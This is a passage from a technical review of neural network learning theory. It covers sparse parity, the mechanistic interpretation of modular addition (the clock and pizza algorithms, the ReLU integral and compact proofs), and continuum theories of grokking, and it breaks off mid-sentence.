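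Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the amount of data. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a result by Kou and colleagues in which a method using only the signs of the gradient learns a $k$-bit parity in about $\log n$ steps, with batches of about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Experimenters often choose shorter inputs for larger parities. For example, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tested parities with 2 relevant bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50.

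### Why finite networks learn parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained finite networks on the targets that the limit rules out. Their 15 main configurations ranged from single neurons with a zigzag or sine activation to two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons. The inputs had $n$ = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, and the batch sizes ran from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one learning rate gave perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, a power of $n$ with an exponent proportional to $k$, though the exponent was larger for longer inputs.

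The limit doesn't capture this because it sets the starting weights on the relevant bits to zero. With 100 input bits, those weights actually start at about $\pm0.1$. For the target $x_1x_2x_3$, $w_1$ then changes at a rate proportional to $w_2w_3$, which is about 0.01. The rate for the weight on an irrelevant bit involves a product of four weights, so it is only about 0.0001. The relevant weights therefore change about 100 times as fast as the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

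In about half of the neurons, the signs make the three relevant weights grow together, roughly like $dw/dt = w^2$. The same equation describes how one attention head outgrows the rest in linear attention. Starting from $1/\sqrt{n}$, the weights become large after about $\sqrt{n}$ units of time, which is 10 units for $n=100$ and 100 units for $n=10{,}000$. The 2022 theorem fixes the training time first and then lets $n$ grow, so for large enough $n$ training ends before the weights have grown. A function that is never learned in this limit may still be learned slowly at every finite $n$.

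The amount of data needed follows from the same numbers. The gradient from a single example has a random part of size about 1, and averaging over $m$ examples reduces it to about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The network therefore needs about $n^2$ examples to detect a signal of size $1/n$, as the leap formula predicts. For a $k$-bit parity the signal is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the network needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples.

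So the missing signal comes from the finite length of the input. Barak and colleagues proved that gradient flow also learns parity in an idealised network that multiplies $k$ linear functions together, each of which reads a separate block of bits, so finite steps are not necessary. Narrowness doesn't explain the learning either, because with 3 relevant bits out of 40, learning time fell as networks got wider and then levelled off. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that width can replace precision. One neuron is enough to identify any $k$-bit parity from a single gradient if the gradient is accurate to about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. If the accuracy doesn't improve with $n$, a construction with about $n^{k-1}$ neurons also works (14,850 neurons for 3 bits out of 100).

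This early growth does not show in the loss. In the idealised network, the error stays above 49 per cent for almost all of training when $k\geq3$ and $n$ is large. A developer who watches only the loss could therefore conclude that a network is learning nothing shortly before it learns the task. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start rose steadily during the plateau, and that this measure could distinguish a network that was learning parity from one trained on noise. They also ruled out random search as the explanation, because it would sometimes succeed almost immediately and none of a million training runs did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

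### Parity and the Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues say that the Discretization Hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else can provide. Parity looks like a counterexample to the hypothesis, because finite networks learn it but their infinite-size limit never does.

But here it is the input length that must be finite, and that is a property of the task. The hypothesis compares a finite network with an infinite one, so both should be given the same task. An infinitely wide network with a 30-bit input also starts with nonzero weights on the relevant bits, and the 2022 theorem does not rule out its learning their parity.

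An intermediate term in the target can also supply the missing signal, as in the table above. Revealing one relevant bit also helps, because it turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) instead made each input one step of a random walk from the previous input. A four-layer network then learned the parity of 5 bits out of 50 from one example at a time. For the same task with independent inputs, the leap formula gives about 6 million steps.

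The second answer seems right, so parity doesn't falsify the hypothesis under the condition stated in the paper that names it. Whether parity can be learned depends on the order of the limits. It is impossible to learn if $n$ grows at a fixed training time, but only slow to learn if the training time grows fast enough along with $n$. The first result therefore doesn't show that a particular model could not have learned a parity-like rule.

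### Transformers that learn parity and lose it again

The theorems assume that every example is new. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) instead trained small transformers on a fixed set of examples, reused many times. Each transformer took a string of 11 bits and had 12 outputs, one for the parity of the first $j$ bits for each $j$ from 0 to 11. The targets $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on form a staircase, but they are separate outputs rather than terms of one sum. Ma trained sixteen transformers on the same 1,280 random strings, including some duplicates, varying only the starting weights and batch order, and tested them on all 2,048 possible strings.

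All 16 runs got every output right on at least 80 per cent of the strings, but the first took 65 passes through the data and the last took 337. Twenty passes before reaching that level, a run had on average 39 per cent of strings completely right and 89 per cent of single outputs right. This hidden progress is partly an effect of the scoring, because one wrong output makes the whole string count as wrong. In the experiments by Barak and colleagues, by contrast, the loss itself was flat. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) looked for earlier signs by recording a network's output for every possible input. The structure of this table of outputs began to change first, then its agreement with the target improved, and accuracy rose last.

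After reaching 80 per cent accuracy, all 16 runs fell below 50 per cent and recovered at least once. Ma calls the fall a retreat. In a second set of runs, the transformers lost the parities of the longest prefixes first and relearned them from shorter to longer, which is the order of the staircase. The staircase theory doesn't predict retreats, because in that theory a network keeps the variables it has found. Retreats may depend on the architecture, since a convolutional network trained on the same task stayed accurate.

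Ma also measured the runs' confidence and agreement, using quantities from the physics of glasses. Each output is a number between $-1$ and $1$. Its average product with the correct answer measures accuracy, its average square measures confidence, and the average product of two runs' outputs measures agreement. Transformers trained on only 64 strings fitted all of them and were almost fully confident on new strings too. But on the new strings, they did no better than chance on the parities of 8 or more bits, and different runs made different mistakes. During retreats, confidence usually fell along with accuracy. The two measures were within 0.05 of each other in 94 per cent of the checks where fewer than half of the strings were completely right. A developer could therefore have used low confidence to detect most retreats, but not the failures of the transformers trained on 64 strings.

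In the infinite-width limit with feature learning, different random seeds give the same function. These transformers clearly don't behave that way, but they are tiny, with about 27,000 weights and 16 numbers to represent each position. Ma makes claims only about finite sizes, and it is an open question whether different runs would still disagree in much larger networks.

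## Modular addition: a learned algorithm read as an integral

For sparse parity, the mean-field equations mainly predict whether a network will learn the task. We can study in more detail what a trained network computes when the task is modular addition. Interpretability researchers worked out most of the algorithm from trained weights, and one group then explained its least understood step by replacing a sum over neurons with an integral.

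### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it places numbers around circles. (Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data.) For an integer frequency $f$, let $k = 2\pi f/p$. The network represents the symbol $a$ by the point $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. Full turns make no difference to an angle, just as multiples of $p$ make no difference to a sum modulo $p$. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the logit

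$$\sum_k \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the sum runs over a few frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

With $p = 59$ and $f = 1$, each step of 1 is a rotation of about 6.1°. Adding 40 and 30 means rotating by 244.1° and then by another 183.1°. The total is 427.1°, or 67.1° after removing a full turn, which is 11 steps. This is correct because 70 is 59 plus 11. The logit is 1 for 11 and $\cos 6.1° = 0.994$ for 12, so a single frequency hardly separates them. With frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, which one trained network used, the logit is 4 for 11 and −1.4 for 12. The next-highest logit is 1.9, for both 30 and 51.

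Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer that used five frequencies. The cosine formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the model's logits, and replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the test loss. When they removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance.

### The clock and the pizza

To rotate by both angles, a network needs products such as $\cos ka\cos kb$, because $\cos(k(a+b)) = \cos ka\cos kb - \sin ka\sin kb$. Attention can multiply, since it weights one token's information by a number that depends on another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and looked at what happens when attention is held constant. The network can then only average the two points:

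$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, along the line at half the total angle. For 40 and 30 with $f = 1$, it is at 213.6°, and its distance from the centre is 0.86. Doubling 213.6° gives 427.1°, or 67.1° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer owns two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the researchers named this algorithm the pizza. Its logits have an extra factor:

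$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

This factor is a weakness when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction gives little information. With $f=1$ and a difference of 29, the factor is only 0.03. Other frequencies can compensate because they arrange the numbers in a different order. For example, a pair that differs by 27 has a factor of 0.03 at frequency 12 but 0.98 at frequency 22.

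Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing all but one circle from a constant-attention network. Its accuracy dropped to 33 per cent overall, and to zero at certain values of $a-b$. With three circles it got 91 per cent of sums right, while a network with ordinary attention got them all right. On single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

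The remaining question was how a layer of ReLU neurons doubles an angle. Zhong and colleagues had run the layer on every possible input and confirmed that it does, but this didn't explain how.

### Turning the neurons into an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the explanation in a constant-attention network with 512 neurons, trained with $p=59$. Nearly every neuron responded to one main frequency. Its input weights followed a cosine wave with some phase $\phi_i$, and its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency with phase $2\phi_i$. Leaving out the neuron's overall strength, it adds this to the logit for $c$:

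$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi_i).$$

The absolute value of the first cosine factors out of the ReLU and becomes the extra factor in the pizza algorithm. If that cosine is negative, the ReLU's input changes sign, but replacing $\phi$ with $\phi+\pi$ reverses this and leaves $\cos(kc+2\phi)$ unchanged, so the sign makes no difference once we average over all phases.

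Within one frequency, the phase is now the only thing that distinguishes the neurons. If there are many of them and their phases cover the circle, the sum is close to an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

To derive it, let $\theta = k(a+b)/2+\phi$ and $\delta = k(a+b-c)$. Then $kc+2\phi = 2\theta-\delta$, and the limits can stay the same because the integral covers a full circle. Expand

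$$\cos(2\theta-\delta) = \cos 2\theta\cos\delta+\sin 2\theta\sin\delta.$$

The sine term integrates to zero, because positive and negative values of $\theta$ cancel. The ReLU is zero wherever $\cos\theta$ is negative, which leaves

$$\cos\delta\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta = \frac{\cos\delta}{2}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}(\cos\theta+\cos3\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{\cos\delta}{2}\Big(2-\frac23\Big) = \frac23\cos\delta.$$

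The ReLU distorts a cosine wave, which adds a component at twice its frequency. The output weights isolate that component, so no single neuron doubles the angle by itself.

The same calculation works for any activation $\sigma$, with $\int\sigma(\cos\theta)\cos2\theta\,d\theta$ in place of $\frac23$. This integral is zero if $\sigma$ is an odd function, such as $x$ or $x^3$. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, ran an experiment that tests this, though they explained the result differently. They trained a ReLU network with $p=23$ and swapped the activation afterwards. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with $|x|$, $x^2$, $x^4$ and $e^x$, and fell to about 4 per cent (chance) with $x$ and $x^3$. This is good evidence on the mechanism test, since the integral shows that the network relies on the even part of the ReLU.

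### How many neurons make an integral?

Suppose that a frequency has $N$ neurons of equal strength with evenly spaced phases, where $N$ is even. The bent wave is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac1\pi+\frac{\cos\theta}{2}+\frac2\pi\Big(\frac{\cos2\theta}{3}-\frac{\cos4\theta}{15}+\frac{\cos6\theta}{35}-\dots\Big).$$

The integral keeps only the $\cos2\theta$ term. A sum over $N$ points can't tell a wave with 2 cycles from one with $N-2$ cycles running the other way, so it also picks up the $\cos((N-2)\theta)$ term. Relative to the term we want, this leading error has size

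$$\frac{3}{(N-2)^2-1}.$$

The error is 3/35, or about 9 per cent, for 8 neurons and 3/195, or 1.5 per cent, for 16. It shrinks like $1/N^2$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt N$ rate for neurons drawn at random.

The phases in real networks are not evenly spaced. For frequency 12, Yip and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.054 radians between neighbouring phases, which implies about 116 neurons. If those neurons' phases were evenly spaced, the error would be 0.02 per cent. But the standard deviation of the gaps was 0.049 radians, almost as large as the average, and independent random phases would produce about the same spread. Random phases with equal weights would typically give an error of 20 to 30 per cent. The measured error was 5 per cent, much lower than random phases would give but much higher than even spacing would.

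An analysis of the activation $x^2$ by He and colleagues suggests why. For this activation, the unwanted terms cancel exactly if the neurons have equal strength and the sums of $e^{2i\phi}$ and $e^{4i\phi}$ over their phases are zero. Three evenly spaced phases make both sums zero, so a few neurons can match the infinite-width integral exactly. Local gaps between phases therefore matter less than overall balance around the circle. In their trained ReLU networks, the corresponding averages were close to zero.

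### The frequencies that the first account missed

Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in this network's logits and the pizza formula 86 per cent, although the pizza formula should describe them well. To find out why, they split the activation into two halves, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac12|x|+\frac12x$. For the absolute-value half alone, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the clock formula 85 per cent.

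The difference came from a weak second wave in each neuron, at twice its main frequency. Neurons with main frequency 12 also responded to 24, and those with 22 responded to 15, which is equivalent to 44 because $59-44=15$. The phase of the second wave was about $2\phi_i+\pi$. The linear half of the ReLU passes this wave straight through, which adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

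When $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, $\cos(k(a-b))$ is close to −1, so the term raises the correct logit where the pizza algorithm is weakest, and when $a=b$, it lowers the correct logit where the algorithm is strongest. This evens out the logits, so a network without multiplication produces outputs that resemble those of the clock algorithm.

The researchers trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron except those dominated by a constant. Another 27 had fewer than 10 mismatched neurons. Of the 100, 78 had cleanly doubled phases at every frequency. Only 54 passed the test for evenly spread phases, which required the average gap between phases to exceed the gaps' standard deviation. I don't think this test shows much, because random phases would pass it about half the time.

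### Compact proofs as a measure of understanding

An explanation can sound right and still leave out something important, as the first pizza account did. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called compact proofs. Anyone can prove how a small network behaves by running it on every input, without understanding it. An explanation that captures real structure should allow a shorter proof that still gives a useful bound on its behavior. The proof's length, measured in computation, and the bound's tightness together measure how much someone has understood.

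Running this network on every input takes about 1.8 million neuron evaluations (512 neurons on 3,481 pairs). Yip and colleagues wanted a bound on the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters. They treated each neuron as a rectangle under the curve in the integral, with its weight as the width. The curve's slope is never more than 2, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are, so at a distance $x$ from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most $2x$. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that holds for every input. A small extra term accounts for output phases that are not exactly doubled.

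| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proved bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 16 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 11 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 16 |

Replacing the whole integral with zero achieves a trivial error bound of 1. The proved bounds are lower, so the integral compresses the network's behaviour. Across the 100 networks with matching frequencies, 295 of 358 frequency groups had measured errors below 0.1, and the median proved bound for those groups was 47 per cent of the trivial bound.

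The bounds are loose because the argument assumes that every error is as large as possible and has the same sign. But a rectangle is usually too tall on one side of its phase and too short on the other, so most of the error cancels. Even for 116 evenly spaced phases, the argument could prove only that the error is below about 20 per cent, while the actual error is 0.02 per cent. In the trained network, crowded and sparse stretches of the circle also partly offset each other, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to account for this efficiently. By the compact-proof standard, this means that the explanation is incomplete, as well as the mathematics.

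The gap between the proved bounds and the measured errors matters for certifying answers. If the four frequencies are equally strong and $a=b$, so that the pizza factor is 1, the correct logit leads by at least 2.1. The answer then stays correct if each logit is off by less than 1.05. The proved bounds together allow an error of 1.4, while the measured errors add up to about 0.1. (The table's errors are relative to the wave's average size, which is 64 per cent of its peak.) The network gets every sum right, but this proof doesn't establish that. The proof also leaves out the second waves and some smaller paths through the network.

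### The same networks as approximate remainders

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret these networks in a more discrete way, using the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

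A neuron can compute a remainder if its frequency divides the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron's response depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Numbers that share such a remainder form a coset. The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no useful cosets. But a neuron of frequency 12 responds similarly to numbers that are 5 apart, because $5\times12 = 60$ is one more than 59. For example, 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 are neighbours on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

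The network finds the answer by combining several of these sets. In the sum of 40 and 30, frequency 12 barely separates the correct answer, 11, from 16, which scores 0.99. Frequency 18 gives 16 a score of −0.99 and effectively rules it out. The paper proves that a number of random frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the correct answer from all the others modulo $n$. By the theorem, 4 frequencies when $n=59$ and 8 when $n=5{,}900$ are enough for an even chance that the correct answer leads by a tenth of its own score.

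In experiments, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically in fully connected networks and in transformers with constant or ordinary attention. One exception was a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned all the roughly $n/2$ available frequencies. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

I'm less sure that "remainder" is the right word for a prime modulus. Any neuron that follows a single cosine wave responds to an approximate coset, so for primes the account comes close to restating the cosine sum. The best evidence that the account adds something to the cosine sum is that networks trained modulo 66 preferred frequencies with exact cosets. But these networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others without exact cosets, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the two kinds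 of neuron.

### Two levels of one algorithm

The two accounts are largely compatible. The integral explains how the neurons of one frequency produce a cosine wave, and the remainder account explains why a few waves are enough to identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues list the number of neurons needed per frequency as an open problem, which the integral at least partly answers by relating that number to the error in the wave.

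The accounts also agree that the clock and the pizza differ less than they first seemed to. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks and found that those with ordinary attention had almost the same first-layer representation as those with constant attention. In both, the points formed a disc, as expected for the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The second waves found by Yip and colleagues support this view, since they show that clock-like logits are not evidence of multiplication.

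If the modulus becomes a hundred times larger, the remainder account predicts roughly twice as many frequencies, while the integral account predicts no change in the error for a given number of neurons per frequency. If the network has separate input weights for $a$ and $b$, each neuron can have two unrelated phases. Averaging over both also averages the pizza factor over the circle, so the dependence on $a-b$ should disappear. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such a ReLU network adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as its width grows. In networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that groups of neurons responded almost equally strongly to all pairs, as predicted.

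With a sine activation, the integral is unnecessary because the neurons can produce the required waves directly. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two sine neurons can add any fixed number of inputs exactly. A ReLU network of the type it studies needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons to add $m$ inputs modulo $p$, which means at least 16 neurons for a thousand inputs modulo 59.

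Both accounts depend on each neuron settling into one main frequency, which training doesn't always produce. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) constructs a case in which a single-neuron network fails to do so. Width seems to help, since McCracken and colleagues found that single waves fitted the neurons better in wider networks. The integral is therefore probably least reliable in narrow networks, which have too few neurons to fill the circle and are more likely to mix frequencies within a neuron.

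## When and in what order modular addition is learned

A network often fits its training sums long before it learns to add by rotation. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) trained networks of 2,048 neurons on 2,016 of the 5,041 sums modulo 71. The networks showed this delay, known as grokking, when trained with a little weight decay, but did not generalise without it.

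Too much weight decay also prevents generalisation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports training networks on 80 per cent of the sums modulo 113, with random answers for a tenth of the training sums. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training sums, including those with random answers, and got no test sums right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it got almost all the test sums right but still reproduced the random answers. At 0.0005 it generalised and forgot the random answers, and at 0.001 training failed to converge.

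Several continuum theories address when the change happens and which frequencies the network ends up with. Most leave out the memorising phase because they model training on the complete addition table.

### Two kinds of neuron

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer that squares each neuron's input and minimises squared error. The network trains by gradient flow with weight decay and added noise until the probability distribution of its weights stops changing. In this setting, the network groks as the noise, the width or the amount of data changes, rather than as training continues.

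The theory's main object is the adaptive kernel,

$$Q(x,x') = \sigma_a^2\,\big\langle \phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation, $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the output weights, and the brackets average over the neurons. In the lazy regime this average is fixed, but here it and the network's error depend on each other, so the solution must be self-consistent.

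Modular addition simplifies the problem because its table has many symmetries. If $p$ is prime, multiplying $a$, $b$ and the answer by the same nonzero number leaves the table unchanged. As a result, the network's error is always the target times a single number $e$, which is 1 before learning and 0 when the network is perfect. Each frequency in a neuron also gets its own separate distribution. Let $s$ be the squared strength of a neuron's input waves at one frequency, taking the waves for $a$ and $b$ to be equally strong. The probability of $s$ is then proportional to $\exp(-p\,S(s))$, with

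$$S(s) = s - u\,e^2s^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}s^3,\qquad u = \frac{2\sigma_a^2p^2}{N\sigma^4},$$

where $N$ is the width and $\sigma^2$ the noise. The first term is ordinary weight decay. The second favours waves that reduce the error, and the third is an extra penalty that keeps the weights finite.

When $u$ is small, $S$ has a single minimum at $s=0$, and the neurons are random. As $u$ grows, a second minimum forms far from zero. The two minima are equally deep when $ue^2 = 2\sqrt{\gamma/3}$, with the second at $s=\sqrt{3/\gamma}$. Physicists call this transition first-order because the new state exists at a distance from the old one before it becomes more probable. A neuron therefore jumps between the two states instead of changing gradually.

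The network as a whole changes more gradually. Each neuron that jumps reduces $e$, which makes jumping less favourable for the rest, so the two minima stay equally deep while more neurons move from one to the other. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to droplets condensing from vapour. With their settings ($p=401$ and $N=1{,}000$), the condition above gives a mixed phase between noise levels of 0.236 and 0.176. Their numerical solution gives about 0.227 and 0.175, and the error falls from 1 to about 0.7 over that range.

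### Predicting the critical amount of data

This calculation uses the complete addition table. It has no held-out sums, so it can't say what fraction of the table a network needs. The paper's prediction about data comes from another task, in which the target is a linear function plus a small cubic one, both along a single hidden direction in $d$ dimensions. There $u = n^2\sigma_a^2/(\sigma^4dN)$ for $n$ examples, and the transition comes at $u\approx30.2$. Rearranging gives

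$$n_c \approx \sigma^2\sqrt{30.2\,dN/\sigma_a^2}.$$

With $d=150$, $N=700$ and $\sigma_a^2=8/700$, the critical number is 3,000 examples at a noise level of 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks to check this. The networks began to learn the cubic part near the predicted noise level, and the change became sharper as the problem size increased. The researchers tested noise levels 0.05 apart, so the experiment locates the transition only roughly. The histograms of neuron weights also matched the predicted two-state distribution, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism. In another experiment, with 600 examples and about seven million passes through the data, networks of width 700 showed the late, sharp fall in test loss that is typical of grokking, but the theory does not predict when it happens.

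A network that keeps its random features fails at modular addition because, before the transition, the kernel gives equal weight to $(p-1)^2$ different wave patterns. The network therefore needs about $p^2$ examples, which is the whole addition table. Far fewer examples contain enough information to learn the task. Huang and Li proved that for a network with a few sine neurons, a number of examples proportional to $p$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

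### Would the theory have found the algorithm?

Vaintrob and Greenspan claim that this theory would have supplied the trigonometric algorithm "for free", which is largely true for the input weights. The table's symmetries lead to Fourier waves, and the second minimum leaves their phases unconstrained, as in trained networks.

Rubin and colleagues average over the output weights, so their result leaves out part of the algorithm, the rule that a neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. A further calculation could probably recover this rule, because the output layer is a linear fit to the hidden neurons. A more serious problem is that they chose the extra penalty to make the frequencies separate. A neuron's strength at one frequency then has no effect on its strength at another, so a neuron can carry many frequencies at once, whereas trained neurons usually end up with one.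 With a more natural penalty, the researchers obtained qualitatively similar results, but only approximately.

The modular-addition part of the paper also reports no newly trained networks and relies on agreement with experiments that Andrey Gromov had published. Researchers would have known from the theory to look for waves, which is probably the hardest part to guess, but they would still have had to work out how the network combines them.

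### Idle and active neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, bring time back. They study networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights, and approximate gradient flow by alternating between two steps. While the loss is flat, every idle neuron moves independently to increase its utility,

$$\mathcal U_i = \mathbb E_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\,r(x)\rangle\big],$$

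where $f_i$ is the neuron's output and $r$ is the network's remaining error. When one neuron becomes large enough to affect the error, it joins the active set. The active neurons then minimise the loss together, which gives a new $r$, and the idle neurons start again. In the simple regression model that Pesme and Flammarion solved, this procedure provably gives the same jumps between saddles as gradient flow with vanishing initial weights. For networks in general, the correspondence is unproved.

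For modular addition with a squaring activation, an idle neuron quickly turns towards the direction with the highest utility $\mathcal U$ while its size $\nu$ stays small. The size then grows as $d\nu/dt = 3\,\mathcal U\nu^2$, so a neuron that starts at size $\nu_0$ becomes active after a time of about $1/(3\,\mathcal U\nu_0)$. Utility is highest when all of a neuron's weights follow a single frequency.

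The order of the frequencies depends on how the experimenter encodes the symbols. Kunin and colleagues represent $a$ by a fixed list of $p$ numbers, shifted round by $a$ places, and the network has to output the list shifted by $a+b$. If this list contains a wave of frequency $k$ with Fourier coefficient $\hat x_k$, the greatest possible utility at that frequency is proportional to $|\hat x_k|^3$. Learning it lowers the loss by $|\hat x_k|^2/p$. They tested this with $p=20$ and a list made of three waves:

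| Frequency | Coefficient | Relative growth rate of an idle neuron | Loss after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1/64 | 0 |

The loss starts at 6.56. A network of 18 neurons learned the three waves in the predicted order. When the researchers simulated the alternation from the same starting weights, the strength of each wave closely matched its strength under real gradient descent. The researchers proved that six neurons per frequency are enough to reach the lowest possible loss, and this network has exactly six for each wave.

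This is a good result on the prediction test, but the experimenters built the order into the encoding. The usual encoding gives each symbol its own input, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The Fourier coefficients of that list all have the same size, so the theory predicts no order. The network also trains on the full table, so training and test loss are always the same and the plateaus are not grokking.

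### How a neuron settles on one frequency

With the usual encoding, the random starting weights decide. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives how, for a network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, by expanding the activation around zero:

$$\sigma(h) \approx c_1h+\tfrac12c_2h^2.$$

The linear term contributes almost nothing on the complete table, because every answer is equally likely given $a$ alone. The rest depends on how often each combination of $a$, $b$ and answer occurs. These frequencies form matrices that cyclically shift a list, and the patterns that all such shifts preserve are the Fourier waves. The waves therefore follow from the data and don't have to be assumed.

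For one neuron and one frequency, let the complex numbers $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ give the strength and phase of the wave in the weights from $a$, from $b$ and to the output. The approximate flow is

$$\dot{\hat u} = C\hat w\hat v^*-\lambda\hat u,\qquad \dot{\hat v} = C\hat w\hat u^*-\lambda\hat v,\qquad \dot{\hat w} = C\hat u\hat v-\lambda\hat w,$$

where the star reverses a phase, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $C$ is a constant. Different frequencies don't affect one another. If the three strengths are equal to $z$ and the output phase is the sum of the input phases, this reduces to

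$$\dot z = Cz^2-\lambda z.$$

A wave grows only if it starts above $\lambda/C$, and weight decay also slows the waves that do grow. With $C=1$ and no weight decay, a wave that starts at 0.010 becomes large at about time 100. With $\lambda=0.009$, the same wave becomes large at time 256, and one that starts at 0.008 dies away. Without weight decay, the equation is the same as the one that describes how one attention head outgrows the rest.

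He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They proved that in each neuron, the frequency with the largest starting strength and the best-matched phases outgrows the others, and they compared this process to a lottery.

Several checks supported the small-weight flow. Its direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true gradient, or an angle of roughly 26 degrees. In a small test with $p=7$, about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the flow correctly predicted that frequency for 93 per cent of those neurons. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there are only three frequencies at $p=7$. Networks with linear or tanh activations, which have no squared term, generalised poorly, while those with a squaring activation generalised well. ReLU networks also generalised, but the expansion doesn't cover them because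 ReLU has a corner at zero.

The best evidence is a prediction for a different task, the XOR of two six-bit numbers. For this task, the same method predicts Hadamard patterns, which take only two values, instead of Fourier waves, and trained networks did develop neurons with these patterns. This is closer than modular addition to a case where theory predicts a mechanism before anyone has looked for it.

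However, waves can grow in the flow even when $\lambda=0$, whereas the real network trained without weight decay memorised its training set and failed every test sum. The failure presumably comes from terms that fit individual training examples, which the theory treats as random error around the flow for the full table.

One part of the paper deals with memorising. Early in training, the loss falls faster on randomly labelled sums than on correct ones. Training on one example helps with another if they share both an input symbol and an answer. Two correct sums can't share both, since changing $b$ while keeping $a$ always changes the answer, but two sums can if at least one has a random label. When a tenth of the labels on the full table are random, a randomly labelled sum has about two such matches, and a correct one has about 0.2.

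### Why memorising comes first

Tian gives the most direct explanation of the delay. At first, only the output layer learns anything useful. It fits the training sums using the hidden layer's random features, and the signal it passes back to that layer is mostly noise. Without weight decay, the output layer can eventually fit the training sums perfectly, leaving no error for the hidden layer to learn from. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect. The remaining error carries information about the answers, and the hidden neurons begin to learn from it.

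While that signal is weak, each neuron moves uphill on an energy,

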